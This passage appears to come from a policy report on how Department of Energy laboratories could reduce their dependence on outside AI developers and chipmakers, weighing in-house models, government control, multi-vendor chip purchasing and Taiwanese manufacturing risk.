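An in-house model gives the most protection against companies, because no outside developer could refuse a use, raise the price or retire it. It does not protect against the government, which caused both losses in 2026. Congress could stop paying for a successor, and a president could change the model's rules, restrict who may use it or cancel it. A laboratory that used only its own model would also depend on a single supplier again. DOE could withstand the February order without owning a frontier model, because it needed only one good model from a company the president had not banned and already had OpenAI's and Google's.

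### Chips, which an in-house model would still need

A laboratory that trained its own model would still depend on chipmakers. Nvidia's chips power Venado and are to power Solstice, AMD's power Frontier, El Capitan and Lux, and Intel's power Aurora. Buying from three designers gives DOE some protection against a dispute with one of them, but software tuned for one designer's chips may need months of work before it runs well on another's. Nvidia and AMD also both rely mainly on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their most advanced chips, so a war or an earthquake in Taiwan could delay chips from both.

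A chipmaker's refusal to sell would reduce DOE's computing capacity gradually. If 5% of a machine's chips failed each year and DOE could not buy replacements, a machine with 100,000 chips would still have about 81,000 after four years. Scientists could keep using the models they had, whereas Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline within hours.

Slow damage can still be serious: Intel's cancelled and late chips helped to delay Aurora from 2018 to 2024, far longer than any known interruption to Claude. A similar delay would ruin a plan to train frontier models, because the machine would arrive several generations too late. A laboratory with a modest number of users could run an open-weight model on a few dozen chips, including old ones, but it would need about 100,000 recent chips, and a new set every few years, to pretrain a rival to the leading models. Training in-house would therefore free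 DOE from depending on AI developers but make it much more dependent on Nvidia and AMD.

DOE can limit this dependence by continuing to buy chips from at least two designers, keeping spare parts, and paying staff to maintain software that runs on each designer's chips. These measures would be worthwhile even if the laboratories never pretrained a large model, since their simulations need the same machines.
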